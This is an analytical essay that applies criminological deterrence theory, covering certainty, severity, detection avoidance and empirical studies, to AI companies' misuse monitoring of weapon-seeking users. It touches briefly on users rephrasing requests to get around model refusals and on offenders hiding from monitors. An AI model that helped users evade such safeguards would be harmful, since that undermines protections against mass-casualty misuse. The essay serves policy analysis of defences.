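# Certainty and Severity of Punishment in Deterring AI Misuse

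## What deterrence means and how AI companies respond to misuse

Deterrence means discouraging people from an act by giving them reason to expect that it will harm them or fail. Criminologists have mostly studied the expectation of harm, especially the threat of punishment. NIJ's *Five Things About Deterrence* (2016), a short guide from the US Justice Department's research agency, describes a theory in which people weigh the benefits of a crime against the harm it might bring them. The guide draws on a 2013 essay by the criminologist Daniel Nagin, and its main finding is that a high chance of getting caught deters crime far better than a harsh penalty does.

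Companies that offer AI models over the internet, such as OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, and Anthropic, the maker of Claude, are well placed to catch misuse because they can review what users type. This misuse monitoring uses automated and human review to find prohibited activity and act on it. Among the gravest things the companies look for are requests for help with a weapon that could kill a great many people, such as a dangerous pathogen. The usual penalty is mild, a closed account. If likely detection deters better than harsh punishment, the mildness may not matter much. But that finding is about ordinary crime, and it isn't obvious that it applies to someone who wants AI help with a mass-casualty weapon, who may act out of conviction or work for a government that will never prosecute.

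### Certainty, severity and celerity

A jeweller might post a guard by the shop door, keep the best pieces in a locked case, and put up a sign promising to prosecute thieves.

Certainty is the probability that an offence leads to a sanction, which is any loss or hardship imposed because of the offence. The guard raises this probability, but he has to notice the theft, the owner has to press charges, and a court has to convict. Most of the evidence on certainty concerns getting caught, the first of these steps. Severity is how much the sanction hurts the person who receives it, so a fine that ruins one thief may barely affect another. Celerity is how soon the sanction follows the offence. A thief doesn't know the true odds of any of this and acts on a guess about the chance of getting caught, which criminologists call perceived risk.

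The preference for certainty over severity dates back at least to the Enlightenment. In *Of Crimes and Punishments* (1764), Cesare Beccaria argued that a small punishment people cannot escape makes a stronger impression than a terrible one they hope to avoid. He thought this hope weakens deterrence and that examples of impunity encourage it. He also held that severity tends to defeat itself. Offenders who face a dreadful penalty will commit further crimes to escape it. People also grow used to cruelty, so that after a century breaking on the wheel frightens them no more than prison once did. Laws that are too cruel to last are eventually changed or go unenforced, which makes punishment less certain. Beccaria considered a penalty large enough once it exceeds the benefit the offender expects from the crime. In that calculation he included the certainty of punishment and the loss of the expected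 benefit, as when a thief has to return a stolen necklace.

Beccaria argued for swift punishment (celerity) because the shorter the gap between a crime and its punishment, the more firmly people associate the two, until they see the punishment as the crime's natural effect. He thought this mattered most for people who act on the most immediate association. He thought remote consequences do occur to people of greater understanding and to those "passionately attached to a single object". He also believed that most great crimes come from sudden passion. But a plot to build a weapon takes planning, and the plotter closely resembles the single-minded person to whom remote consequences do occur, so Beccaria's case for speed seems weakest there.

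The English philosopher Jeremy Bentham turned these ideas into rules. The basic rule in *Of the Proportion Between Punishments and Offences*, a chapter of his *Introduction to the Principles of Morals and Legislation* (1789), is that the value of the punishment must outweigh the profit of the offence; otherwise the punishment is wasted. He wrote "value" rather than "quantity" to include certainty and proximity, his term for celerity. Profit usually comes sooner and more surely than punishment, so he wrote that legislators must make a punishment more severe where it falls short in certainty or proximity. For habitual offences that are rarely detected, such as counterfeiting, the penalty should also cover the profit from undetected crimes.

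When offenders are unlikely to be caught, Beccaria wants magistrates to be more vigilant, while Bentham would increase the penalty to compensate. Whether a larger penalty can compensate depends on how offenders weigh risk, which economists later modeled formally.

Beccaria and Bentham both saw that the severity of punishment has a limit. Beccaria observed that the human body can suffer only so much, however enormous the crime. Bentham criticised laws that fix the punishment while the profit from the crime can grow to exceed it. He counted as profit any pleasure or advantage the offender expects, not only money. By that definition the triumph of a cause is a profit, and a true believer may value it more than he fears anything a court can impose. Bentham insisted that everyone calculates to some degree, even madmen. But he thought greed was the passion that most leads people to calculate, and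 a mass-casualty attacker need not be greedy.

### Frightening people, removing them and blocking them

A shop sign threatening prosecution works on people who have never stolen anything. This is general deterrence, the prevention of offences by threat among people who have not been punished. If a guard catches a thief, and she pays a fine and decides never to steal again, the effect of the punishment on her later conduct is specific deterrence. Sending her to prison instead would also incapacitate her, meaning that she couldn't rob the shop while she was there, even if the sentence didn't frighten her. A single prison term can have all three effects, which makes them easy to confuse. NIJ distinguishes incapacitation from deterrence, saying that prison keeps offenders off the street but long sentences do little to discourage future crime. The difference matters a great deal with a determined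 attacker, because incapacitation doesn't depend on the attacker's state of mind.

The locked case deters theft by making it likely to fail, without threatening anyone, and a thief who can see that may not bother. The American political scientist Glenn Snyder named this "deterrence by denial" during the Cold War, when strategists were asking how to keep the Soviet Union from invading Western Europe. He distinguished it from "deterrence by punishment", which discourages an act by threatening a penalty afterward. For Snyder, punishment meant nuclear retaliation, and denial meant having enough troops on the ground to stop an advance. *An introduction to deterrence by denial* (Rushby, 2025) dates the two terms to a 1960 article, but *Glenn Snyder’s Deterrence Theory and NATO’s Deterrence Strategy during the Cold War* (Yamashita) cites a Princeton monograph by Snyder from January 1959 with both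 terms in its title.

Yamashita also draws a comparison from that monograph that connects Snyder's distinction to Beccaria's. A threat of punishment promises great damage, but its probability is generally low because the defender may hesitate to carry it out, and the attacker finds the damage hard to estimate. Denial promises less damage but with high probability, and the attacker can estimate the damage fairly easily. Punishment therefore tends to be strong on severity and denial on certainty. Denial measures resist every attempt, whereas the courts see only the offenders who are caught. Someone who accepts Beccaria's argument for certainty thus has some reason to spend money on denial before legal action.

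Many strategists consider denial the more reliable approach. Rushby reports that Michael Mazarr and Lawrence Freedman both hold this view, Freedman because a defender who has to act on the threat ends up in control of the situation. But Bryan Clark and Dan Patt, writing about American defence policy, call the concept vague and doubt that it works against newer, less overt forms of aggression.

Snyder admitted that no sharp line separates the two functions. The guard, for example, can both wrestle the necklace back and deliver the thief to the police. The line between discouraging an attempt and merely defeating it is also blurred. Deterrence works on the enemy's intentions, as Yamashita quotes Snyder, and defence on the enemy's capability. A hidden lock stops the thief without having discouraged her. The analyst Paul Davis, whose work Rushby also surveys, therefore includes in his definition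 that the adversary has to see a credible capability to prevent the gains. A visible lock, though, can make thieves more likely to turn to easier targets, as Swan notes in *Traditional Deterrence, Contemporary Insecurity* when explaining denial through the example of securing a car with cameras and anti-theft devices. Criminologists call this displacement, a shift of the offence to another place, method or target in response to enforcement. Displacement is a success for the car's owner, but it may not be for a society worried about a pandemic.

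### What an AI company does, step by step

The first safeguard is the model itself, which developers train to decline certain requests. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) states that the model should refuse requests for instructions, tactics or planning that could meaningfully enable violence, while still discussing violence for historical, factual or preventive purposes. Refusals sometimes fail because users find phrasings that get around the training.

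AI companies also use classifiers, programs that score prompts or answers for danger. A classifier can block an exchange immediately or flag it for later review. A risk report from Anthropic lists real-time classifier guards and offline monitoring as separate measures against chemical and biological weapons misuse. The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Taxonomy of Frontier AI-Bio Misuse Mitigations* (2025), an industry body's catalogue of safeguards, notes that monitoring use over time can identify someone who is systematically gathering weapons knowledge even if no single prompt triggers a filter. It also warns that filters can block many legitimate scientific questions.

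Trained reviewers at OpenAI then read the flagged conversation in context, along with any pattern of earlier behaviour, and either dismiss it, escalate it or find a violation. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* page also describes attribution, in which the company's investigators try, where the evidence allows, to establish which person, organisation or state is behind the activity.

If the reviewers find a serious violation, the company closes the account. OpenAI says it also bans the user's other accounts and tries to detect new ones, and the user can appeal. The company may then share what it learned. Anthropic feeds its findings back into its classifiers and passes some of them to governments, partner organisations and the public. Fox Business reported in September 2026 that Anthropic had disrupted several attempts to use Claude for biological research that could have aided weapons development,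 banned the accounts, and told government authorities and other AI laboratories.

Referral, the report of a particular user to police or another authority, is the last step and a rare one. OpenAI notifies police when a conversation indicates an imminent and credible risk of harm to others; it settles most cases, including bans for violence, directly with the user. (Governments can also come asking. Under a policy from OpenAI (2026), the company hands over user data only in response to valid legal process or in an emergency involving a danger of death or serious injury.)

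AI companies decide separately whether to ban an account and whether to refer it to the police. In a letter to Canada's AI minister, Ann O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, explained that the company had banned an account in June 2025 after its automated system detected it and staff reviewed it. The reviewers saw no credible and imminent planning, so they did not tell the police. The account's owner later carried out the attack in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. OpenAI discovered a second account only after the perpetrator's name became public. O'Leary wrote that under its revised criteria the company would refer the banned account today. DW reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, later apologised for the failure to alert police.

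The steps sort into denial and punishment as follows.

| Step | Counterpart in the shop | Does it deny help? | Does it punish? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model refuses | The locked case | Yes | No |
| A classifier blocks the exchange | A second lock | Yes | No |
| A classifier flags it and staff investigate | The guard watches a customer | Not by itself | Not by itself |
| The company closes the account | The owner bars the thief | Yes, at that company | Yes, mildly |
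| The company shares its findings | The owner warns other shops | Yes, if others act on the warning | Only if an authority takes it up |
| The company refers the user | The owner calls the police | Yes, if police stop the plot | Yes, if a sanction follows |

Closing an account is hard to classify because it both incapacitates and punishes the user. It incapacitates them only at one company, and only while that company can recognise them if they return. Its severity as a punishment depends on the user, since a working biologist who relies on the model every day loses more than someone who opened an account last week for a single purpose.

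Most of these measures are designed to block misuse rather than deter it. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes Google DeepMind's strategy against misuse, which aims to prevent threat actors from accessing dangerous capabilities, and lists monitoring alongside security, access restrictions and safeguards in the model. The Frontier Model Forum's catalogue mentions deterrence under identity checks, because a user whose real name is attached to an account may hesitate to ask for a bioweapon design. The catalogue also includes an experimental safeguard that quietly slows down or degrades answers to suspicious users. It could not deter them even in principle, because they are not supposed to notice it.

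Companies have a reason for this kind of secrecy. The Forum points out that outright refusals may lead malicious users to vary their approach, which makes misuse harder to detect. Letting users know they are being watched helps discourage misuse but may hinder investigations, so a company can't fully achieve both aims.

### Three kinds of user

Who is misusing an AI system matters as much as the safeguards. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers many sorts of misuse by suspected state-sponsored groups, criminals seeking money, and politically motivated individuals, among others. Grouping people by what a sanction would mean to them is more useful for questions about deterrence. Three types are enough for this purpose, though real people mix them and can move from one to another.

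The opportunist would take dangerous help from an AI if it were easy to get, much as some customers would pocket a ring left on the counter. The motive might be curiosity, a grudge or money. But this person has a job, a reputation or at least their freedom, and would not risk losing these for the project.

The ideologically motivated attacker wants the deaths, or what the deaths are supposed to bring about, for the sake of a cause. In the shop example, this is the person who smashes the case at noon and waits for the police to arrive. Such an attacker has already accepted prison, and perhaps death, but may still care about getting caught too early, since that would wreck the plan.

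The state-backed user works for a government or under its protection. He is like a shoplifter with diplomatic immunity, whom the guard can catch every time but no court will try. Detection can be close to certain while the chance of a legal sanction stays close to zero, so measuring the certainty of punishment by detection alone would badly overstate the threat he faces.

These three people can look alike to the company's reviewers, who see each one as an account and a series of questions. The reviewers may have to decide how to respond before they know which of the three is asking.

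## The offender's calculation: why likelihood and size of punishment have different effects

Where offenders were likely to escape, Beccaria wanted more vigilance and Bentham wanted a larger penalty. The American economist Gary Becker later worked out the mathematics of that choice. *Crime and Punishment* (Becker, 1968) set aside theories about the criminal personality and treated an offence as a decision like any other. A person offends when the expected utility of the offence exceeds what they could get by using their time and resources in another way. Expected utility is the average of how much each possible outcome is worth to the person, weighted by its likelihood.

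### Becker's model

Suppose a thief is considering a necklace in the jeweller's window. Call her income from the theft Y, the sanction (converted into money) f, and the probability that she has to pay it p. Her expected utility from stealing is

EU = p × U(Y − f) + (1 − p) × U(Y)

She steals if this exceeds the utility of leaving the necklace alone. Durlauf and Nagin (2009), in *The Deterrent Effect of Imprisonment*, compare the decision to buying a lottery ticket. Like Bentham's profit, Y isn't limited to money, because it includes what Becker called psychic income.

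Raising either p or f makes the theft less attractive. Comparing their effects fairly requires raising both by the same percentage, because otherwise the result depends on the units. Raising f by one unit matters much more if the unit is a year in prison than if it is an hour.

In the simplest model, a thief is risk neutral, meaning she cares only about the average result. Her expected punishment is p × f, where p is the likelihood of punishment and f is its size, so a 20 percent rise in either increases it by 20 percent. The economist Gordon Tullock found this argument conclusive. He asked why a criminal should care whether he faces a one-in-100 chance of a year in prison or a one-in-1,000 chance of ten years.

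For other people p and f are not interchangeable. A small percentage rise in p costs the thief utility in proportion to p × [U(Y) − U(Y − f)]. The same percentage rise in f costs her p × f × U′(Y − f), where U′ is the slope of her utility curve, or how much one more dollar is worth to her. Dividing both by p × f shows that the rise in p deters her more when

[U(Y) − U(Y − f)] / f > U′(Y − f)

The left side is the average utility she loses per dollar as the fine takes her from Y down to Y − f. The right side is the utility she would lose if the fine were one dollar larger. If her utility curve gets steeper as she gets richer, the first dollars she loses are worth more to her than the last, so the average is larger and p matters more. Economists call someone with such a curve a risk preferrer, because she would rather gamble than accept a sure sum equal to the gamble's average payoff. A risk-averse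 thief's curve flattens as she gets richer, so each additional dollar of fine hurts her more than the last, and raising f deters her more than raising p.

Becker knew that experienced judges thought certainty mattered more than severity, and he concluded that offenders must prefer risk, at least over the range of punishments they actually face. He inferred this preference from how offenders seemed to respond to punishment, so his conclusion depends on the judges being right. *Certainty, Severity, and their Relative Deterrent Effects* disputes their belief, arguing that certainty's greater weight in crime statistics could be an artefact of how researchers set up their equations. Even if the judges were right, offenders need not prefer risk, since several ordinary features of punishment can also make certainty matter more than severity.

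### Becker's case for rare, heavy penalties

Becker concluded from the model that governments should punish rarely but severely, the opposite of what Beccaria advised. Catching and convicting offenders takes police, judges and juries, whereas raising a fine costs the state almost nothing. If offenders are risk neutral, a government can lower p, raise f enough to keep p × f unchanged, and get the same amount of crime for less money. It can keep doing this until p is close to zero and f is very large. If offenders are risk averse, the argument is stronger, because each step also reduces crime.

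*On the Disutility and Discounting of Imprisonment and the Theory of Deterrence* (Polinsky and Shavell, 1999) gives an example of trading likelihood of punishment for longer prison sentences. A state that catches 30 percent of offenders and imprisons them for four years could instead catch 24 percent and imprison them for five. The average is 1.2 years per offence either way. If the fifth year is as bad for the offender as each of the first four, deterrence and prison costs stay the same and the state spends less on police.

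Becker suspected that this saving explained why English-speaking countries in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries punished severely but convicted few offenders. He did not recommend that approach in every case. If offenders prefer risk, the cheapest policy combines a moderate penalty with a real chance of conviction. Juries may also refuse to convict when the penalty is extreme, in which case raising f makes convictions harder to get.

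He also qualified Bentham's rule that a less certain punishment should be more severe. The rule works when either certainty or severity is fixed and the government can adjust only the other. When it can choose both, they should often rise together, because a more damaging offence justifies more spending on detection as well as a heavier penalty. An AI company is closer to the first case. It can't imprison or fine anyone, and the harshest penalty it can impose itself is closing an account. Since it can't make the penalty more severe, it should apply Bentham's rule in reverse and put its effort into detection.

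### Why doubling a sentence doesn't double the threat

Becker's saving depends on the later years of a sentence being as bad as the early ones, which Polinsky and Shavell doubt. Humiliation and brutality may do most of their harm early on, and prisoners can get used to prison or care less about the people they knew outside. Much of the stigma comes from having been in prison at all, so a tenth year adds little to it. Prison could instead become harder to bear with time, in which case longer sentences would deter more than extra arrests. The table gives their examples in units of expected hardship, starting from a 50 percent chance of a ten-year sentence and then raising either the sentence or the probability by a fifth.

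| How bad the years are | 10 years at 50% | 12 years at 50% | 10 years at 60% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every year counts 3 | 15 | 18 | 18 |
| Total hardship is the square of the years | 50 | 72 | 60 |
| The first year counts 200, each later year 10 | 145 | 155 | 174 |
| Every year counts 10, discounted at 25% a year | 22.32 | 23.28 | 26.78 |

The last row adds discounting, the habit of giving less weight to things that are further off. An extra year in prison always comes at the end of the sentence, where it counts least. Polinsky and Shavell calculate that, at a discount rate of 10 percent, doubling a sentence from five years to ten adds only 62 percent to its weight. Doubling the chance of the five-year sentence would add 100 percent. Discounting is also a reply to Tullock, because at the same rate ten years in prison weigh less than seven times as much as one year, so a one-in-1,000 chance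 of ten years weighs about a third less than a one-in-100 chance of one. Many criminologists think offenders are more focused on the present than other people, which would make the difference larger.

Delay before the punishment starts weakens the threat, but doubling a fine still doubles the loss the offender perceives. Someone who discounts at 25 percent a year treats a fine of 100 due in three years as a loss of about 51 today, and a fine of 200 due on the same date as a loss of about 102.

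There is also a limit to what a person can lose. Raising a fine from 100 to 200 takes nothing more from a thief who owns only 100, while doubling the chance of the fine still doubles her expected loss. Similarly, lengthening a prison sentence has no further effect once it exceeds the rest of her life.

These considerations also weaken the case for rare, heavy penalties. If the later years of a sentence hurt less than the earlier ones, a government that catches fewer people must lengthen sentences more than proportionally to deter as much as before. It then pays for more years of prison per offence. The same happens when offenders discount the future more heavily than the state does. Polinsky and Shavell consider this the most plausible case and conclude that the best sentence may then be below the maximum.

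### The cost of getting caught

Some costs start at arrest, whatever the court later decides. A thief may lose her job, her friends or her standing in the neighbourhood. Suppose she has a 5 percent chance of getting caught, that everyone caught receives a sanction worth 100, and that getting caught costs a further 40 socially. If she is risk neutral, her expected cost is

0.05 × (100 + 40) = 7

Doubling the sanction raises the expected penalty from 7 to 0.05 × (200 + 40) = 12. Doubling the probability raises it to 0.10 × (100 + 40) = 14. Without the social cost, either change would have raised it from 5 to 10. The difference of 2 arises because a higher chance of capture also makes the social cost more likely, while a larger sanction does not.

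In practice, courts don't convict everyone. If only half of those caught receive the sanction, the offender's expected loss starts at 4.5. Doubling the sanction raises it to 7, and doubling the chance of capture raises it to 9. Delay also makes a larger sanction less effective relative to a higher chance of capture, because the social consequences of being caught are immediate and the sentence comes later.

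The milder the formal penalty, the greater the advantage of raising the probability of being caught over raising the penalty. Suppose the sanction is 10 instead of 100 and everyone caught receives it. With a 5 percent chance of being caught and a further cost of 40 from other people's reactions, the expected cost is 2.5. Doubling the sanction raises it only to 3, whereas doubling the probability raises it to 5. AI companies may not get this advantage when they close an account, because the closure is private. If nobody else hears of it, the 40 disappears, the expected cost falls to 0.5, and doubling either the sanction or the probability raises it to 1. The advantage of certainty in this example therefore comes from how other people react when they find out.

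These figures leave out the cost of each doubling. A legislature can double a fine with one vote, but doubling the share of thieves who get caught might take twice as many detectives. So 12 could be better value for money than 14, and someone who accepts all these numbers can still agree with Becker about policy. The thief's perceived risk may also be far from 5 percent.

### When every offence carries the maximum penalty

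In Becker's model, a thief chooses only whether to steal, but a real thief also chooses how much to steal and whether to hurt the guard. Stigler (1974), in *The Optimum Enforcement of Laws*, pointed out that a very heavy penalty for a lesser crime removes the offender's reason not to commit a worse one. If the penalty for minor assault is death, the attacker faces no further punishment for murder. If a thief would lose his hand for taking $5, he may as well take $5,000. The principle that expected punishment must rise with the harm done is called marginal deterrence. It implies that lowering the penalty for a lesser crime can prevent more serious ones.

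Expected punishment can rise with the seriousness of the offense even when the penalty doesn't. Stigler expected the state to pursue people who commit larger crimes more tenaciously, which raises their likelihood of punishment (p) even when its size (f) is already at its limit. An AI company that closes the account for any serious violation has no harsher penalty of its own for a user who moves on to something worse, but it can investigate the worse case more thoroughly or reserve referral to the authorities for it.

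Stigler also showed how the risk of capture grows with repeated offences. If the chance of getting caught is p for one offence, the chance of getting caught at least once in n offences is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. At 5 percent per theft, someone who steals twenty times has a 64 percent chance of being caught at least once. The authorities also learn a person's habits after each arrest, which raises p further. Stigler thought this gave thieves a strong incentive to make very few attempts at very large sums, although large targets tend to be better protected. Monitors have far fewer chances to catch a person who needs to succeed only once than to catch a habitual thief.

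### Paying to stay hidden

So far the thief has taken p as given, but in practice she can lower it by spending time and money on not getting caught. Malik (1990), in *Avoidance, Screening and Optimum Enforcement*, added this possibility to the model and found that the highest possible fine is not necessarily the best one, since the effort offenders put into hiding is a loss to society. The legal scholar Chris Sanchirico gave a general account of the problem in *Detection Avoidance* (2006). His "detection avoidance principle" is that punishing an offence discourages it but also gives those who still commit it more reason to cover it up.

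Suppose the thief with an expected cost of 7 can spend 6 on precautions that cut her chance of capture from 5 percent to 1 percent. Her total cost with precautions would be 6 + 0.01 × 140 = 7.4, so she doesn't take them. If the sanction doubles, stealing without precautions costs her 12 and stealing with them costs 6 + 0.01 × 240 = 8.4, so she takes them. The harsher penalty still makes theft less attractive, but it raises her total cost by 1.4 instead of 5 and leads her to take precautions that cut her chance of capture to a fifth of what it was.

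A shopkeeper might accept this trade-off because fewer people will steal. It is worse for anyone trying to prevent a mass-casualty attack, because the plotters who still go ahead are now the ones the authorities are least likely to find.

Precautions do burden the offender, and Sanchirico counts that burden as part of the effective sanction. Some of it is practical, since people who avoid putting things in writing forget details and misunderstand one another. He also shows that a fully rational offender bears all of a small increase in the penalty. She has already spent on hiding up to the point where another dollar saves her exactly a dollar of expected punishment, so adjusting her precautions a little gains her nothing. The thief with the necklace escapes most of the increase in her penalty because it is large and she must take all of her precautions or none.

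More detection can also lead offenders to hide their crimes. If the jeweller doubles the thief's risk, to 10 percent in the open and 2 percent with precautions, the thief takes the precautions and faces a total cost of 8.8. The gap between 14 and 12 has shrunk to one between 8.8 and 8.4, and she is harder to catch than she was at the start. *Deterrence and avoidance* (Nussim and Tabbach, 2009) finds that once offenders can hide, more punishment or more enforcement doesn't necessarily deter crime and may even increase it. In a model of price-fixing cartels by Jensen, Kvaloy and colleagues (2013), higher fines lead firms to hide more, and the lower risk of detection can then lead them to overcharge customers by more. That result appears only when the authorities also run a leniency programme.

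Economists disagree about how much this weakens Becker's case for maximum penalties. Tabbach (2010) argues in *The Social Desirability of Punishment Avoidance* that Malik's conclusion holds for fines, but that when prison is the only punishment, the sentence should still be as long as possible. Langlais argues in *Detection Avoidance and Deterrence* that the fine should still be set at the maximum when offenders' efforts to hide respond more to how often the authorities punish than to how harshly.

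Sanchirico thinks punishing the cover-up works poorly as a remedy because people cover up the cover-up. The rapper Lil' Kim, for example, lied to a grand jury and then lied to the trial jury about having lied. Sanchirico prefers to make hiding less effective. If the jeweller can raise the thief's risk with precautions from 1 percent to 4 percent, then even under the doubled sanction her total is 15.6 with precautions and 12 without them. She therefore goes back to stealing in the open, where the guard is more likely to see her. For a company that monitors misuse, this suggests spending on better ways to recognise people who are trying to hide, even if the detection rate for careless users doesn't change.

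### Do offenders really calculate?

Becker's model is meant to predict how the number of offences changes when p or f changes, and for that it's enough that some people respond. Becker wrote that his approach assumes neither perfect knowledge nor lightning-fast calculation. Few thieves multiply probabilities by fines; some are drunk or desperate, and many have no idea what the penalty is. Suppose a thousand people pass an unguarded display of rings. Conscience stops most of them from stealing, and a few are desperate enough to steal regardless. If thirty waver, a guard by the door can change the number of thefts, even if none of the thirty know the odds of being caught.

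Becker allowed that impulsive robbers, the very young and the insane probably respond less than others do. He also cited his earlier work suggesting that impulsive buyers may cut back as much as rational ones when a price rises. Critics can still object that hardly anyone responds to the specific penalties that legislators adjust. Sanchirico cites a 2004 review by Paul Robinson and John Darley that found no general effect from the wording of criminal laws or from sentencing practice, but allowed that changes in policing might have one. This objection applies more to severity than to the model, because an offender can notice a guard without having read the penal code.

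The reply concerns the total number of offences, which limits its use against the gravest crimes. A shop that deters twenty-nine of the thirty waverers has nearly solved its problem. But if thirty people were considering releasing a dangerous pathogen, the one who went ahead could do almost as much damage as all thirty together.

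## What studies of crime show about certainty and severity

Becker accepted the view of experienced judges that the certainty of punishment deters more than its severity. Researchers have since tested this view with crime records and field experiments, and most reviewers of that work agree with the judges. In his review *Deterrence*, Nagin comes to the narrower conclusion that the certainty of apprehension deters more effectively than the severity of the legal consequences.

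Nagin specifies apprehension because punishment takes several steps. Suppose the police catch 10 percent of thieves, prosecutors charge 80 percent of those caught, courts convict 75 percent of those charged, and judges send half of those convicted to prison. A thief's chance of prison is then 0.10 × 0.80 × 0.75 × 0.50, or 3 percent. The state could double that chance either by catching twice as many thieves or by imprisoning everyone it convicts. In Becker's simplest model, the two reforms deter equally. Nagin points out that nearly all the evidence for certainty concerns the chance of being caught, so it does not support laws that make prison mandatory. NIJ likewise knows of no evidence that deterrence grows when conviction or imprisonment becomes more likely. That is mostly because there is little research on the later steps, which may matter more than studies have shown.

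### Why the early studies failed

In the 1960s and 1970s, researchers compared American states, measuring certainty as prison admissions divided by reported crimes and severity as the median time prisoners served. Durlauf and Nagin report that these studies consistently found less crime where certainty was higher and no systematic relation between crime and severity. They don't trust this result, although it appears to support Beccaria.

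One reason is that crime and punishment affect each other. A crime wave can overload the courts so that a smaller share of offenders goes to prison, in which case high crime causes low certainty. It can also frighten legislators into lengthening sentences, which would hide any deterrent effect of the longer sentences.

Another problem is inaccurate crime counts. Suppose two towns each have 1,000 burglaries and send 50 burglars to prison, but police in the first town record every burglary and police in the second record only half. On paper, the second town has half as much crime and twice the certainty of punishment (10 percent instead of 5), though the towns are identical. Both measures are calculated from the number of recorded crimes, so recording errors can make higher certainty appear to go with less crime.

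The studies also mixed deterrence with incapacitation, since either could explain why a state that imprisons more thieves has less theft.

In the 1990s researchers began to follow states over time, but most related crime to the number of people in prison. Durlauf and Nagin think researchers can learn little about deterrence from this. A state that imprisons 100 thieves a year for one year each has as many prisoners as a state that imprisons ten a year for ten years each, although one relies on certainty and the other on severity.

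Interviewing prisoners doesn't help measure deterrence either. In *The General Preventive Effects of Punishment*, Andenas (1966) observed that someone who interviews a thousand prisoners learns about a thousand people the law failed to deter, and misses the people it did deter. He also complained that hardly anyone was doing empirical research on the question. The better later studies mostly rely on experiments, or on events that changed punishment or policing for reasons unrelated to the crime rate.

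### Longer sentences

California's "three strikes" law of 1994 greatly increased the severity of punishment for repeat offenders. Under the original law, anyone with two strikes (convictions for serious or violent felonies) who committed another felony, even a minor one, faced 25 years to life. Eric Helland and Alexander Tabarrok (2007) studied former prisoners who had been tried twice for serious or violent felonies. Some had two strikes, while others had only one because they were convicted of a lesser offence in one of the trials. That difference could depend on the quality of a witness or lawyer, so the two groups should have been similar apart from the sentence they risked. According to Nagin, the two-strike group's arrest rate was about 20 percent lower. Helland and Tabarrok found no such gap in Illinois or New York, which had no comparable law.

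This is a small effect for such a large increase in punishment. Helland and Tabarrok assumed that the law raised the typical sentence from a little over five years to 22. *The impacts of incarceration on crime* (Roodman, 2017) uses those figures and a somewhat lower estimate of the fall in arrests to calculate that each 10 percent added to a sentence cut crime by 1.2 percent.

Roodman, who was reviewing the research for a charitable funder, also reran the analysis on the original data and came away less convinced. The people with two strikes had fewer arrests to begin with, 7.6 on average against 8.5, so they might have offended less anyway. And the effect was largely confined to drug crime. The two-strike group had 31 percent fewer drug arrests, but almost exactly as many arrests for the major violent and property crimes. (The margin of error on the second comparison is wide enough to hide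 a real effect.)

Three-strikes laws may even have increased homicides. Marvell and Moody (2001), in *Lethal effects of three strikes*, associated the laws with 10 to 12 percent more homicides in the short run and 23 to 29 percent more in the long run. Their explanation is that a robber who already faces life in prison loses little by killing the witness, which resembles Stigler's point about marginal deterrence. There is some reason to doubt these estimates, since Durlauf and Nagin criticise an earlier study by the same two researchers for treating a correlation between trends as the effect of a policy. In Roodman's reanalysis, murder arrests were several times as common among Californians with two strikes, but he gives this result little weight because there were so few such arrests.

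Richmond, Virginia, tried longer sentences for gun crime through a programme called Project Exile. Federal prosecutors took on gun crimes committed by people with felony records, because federal law punished them far more severely than Virginia law did. Steven Raphael and Jens Ludwig compared Richmond's gun homicide rate with rates in cities that had similar homicide trends before the programme. They also compared homicide arrests of adults and juveniles within Richmond. According to Nagin, they found no apparent deterrent effect.

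Florida's treatment of offenders who turn 18 provides a cleaner test. They go to adult court, where punishment is both more likely and harsher, and little else about them changes overnight. If the threat deterred them, offending should drop abruptly at 18. David Lee and Justin McCrary looked for that drop in the records of about 64,000 young people with an earlier arrest and found one too small to distinguish from zero. They did find an incapacitation effect. Within 30 days, police rearrested 18 percent of those arrested just before turning 18 but only 8 percent of those arrested just after, presumably because more of the second group were behind bars.

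Randi Hjalmarsson used a national survey of young men to check whether teenagers noticed that the law had changed for them when they reached the age of majority. They had, a little. On average, their estimate of the chance of going to jail for stealing a car rose by 5.2 percentage points, but she found no convincing evidence that they committed fewer crimes. Her result bears on certainty as well as severity, because the young men thought jail had become more likely after an offence.

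The best evidence that severity deters crime comes from Italy. In August 2006 the government released about 22,000 prisoners, more than a third of the total, by suspending up to three years of their sentences. Anyone who committed another serious crime within five years would serve the suspended time on top of the new sentence. If two robbers had equal sentences but one had 24 months left and the other had 12, the first faced a year more than the second for the same future robbery, only because he had started his term later.

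Francesco Drago, Roberto Galbiati and Pietro Vertova (2009) followed the released prisoners for seven months, during which about 11.5 percent returned to prison. Each additional month of suspended sentence lowered a person's chance of returning by 0.16 percentage points, so the extra year would lower the first robber's chance by nearly two points. They estimate that a 10 percent longer expected sentence reduces crime by about 7 percent, roughly six times Roodman's figure for California.

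But the first robber has also spent a year less in prison, and if prison makes people more criminal, that alone could explain why he behaves better. Roodman guesses that deterrence explains much of the result, though he doubts the data can settle the question. He also thinks this threat was unusually vivid. Each of these people had just left prison and knew that a new crime could bring back the suspended months, while a legislature that lengthens sentences is not addressing anyone in particular.

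David Abrams (2012) looked for the same effect in police records from about 500 American jurisdictions. Many states add prison time when an offender uses a gun. Most armed robbers would spend the next few years in prison anyway, so a fall in robbery soon after such a law can't be due to keeping more of them locked up. Gun robberies were about 18 percent lower three years after the laws took effect. Abrams also examined gun assaults and laws that set minimum sentences, which made four combinations of crime and law. Roodman notes that only one of the four showed a clear effect and warns against remembering that one and forgetting the rest.

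Research on the death penalty doesn't help either side, since NIJ quotes the National Academy of Sciences as calling it uninformative.

Nagin interprets the results on imprisonment as showing that severity has diminishing returns. Some prison deters more than none, and lengthening a short sentence may deter further, but adding years to a long one adds little deterrence. This fits Polinsky and Shavell's example in which the first year in prison causes most of the harm. Roodman, however, concludes that tougher sentences hardly deter at all. He also doubts the research itself, because he obtained the data for eight studies and found serious statistical problems in seven.

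### More police in sight

In September 1944 the German forces occupying Denmark arrested the entire Danish police force. Nagin reports that street crimes such as robbery rose sharply, while crimes such as fraud were less affected. In *Does Patrol Prevent Crime?*, Sherman and Weisburd (1992) cite Copenhagen insurance reports showing a tenfold increase in both robberies and property crime. Wartime hardship may have contributed to the increase, though it had begun well before that September.

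Nagin explains that controlling robbery depends heavily on visible police. Their presence presumably does little to deter fraud, which relies on paperwork and persuasion. Asking an AI model for help with a weapon is closer to fraud in this respect because it happens in private, although the AI company can review the conversation and police on patrol cannot.

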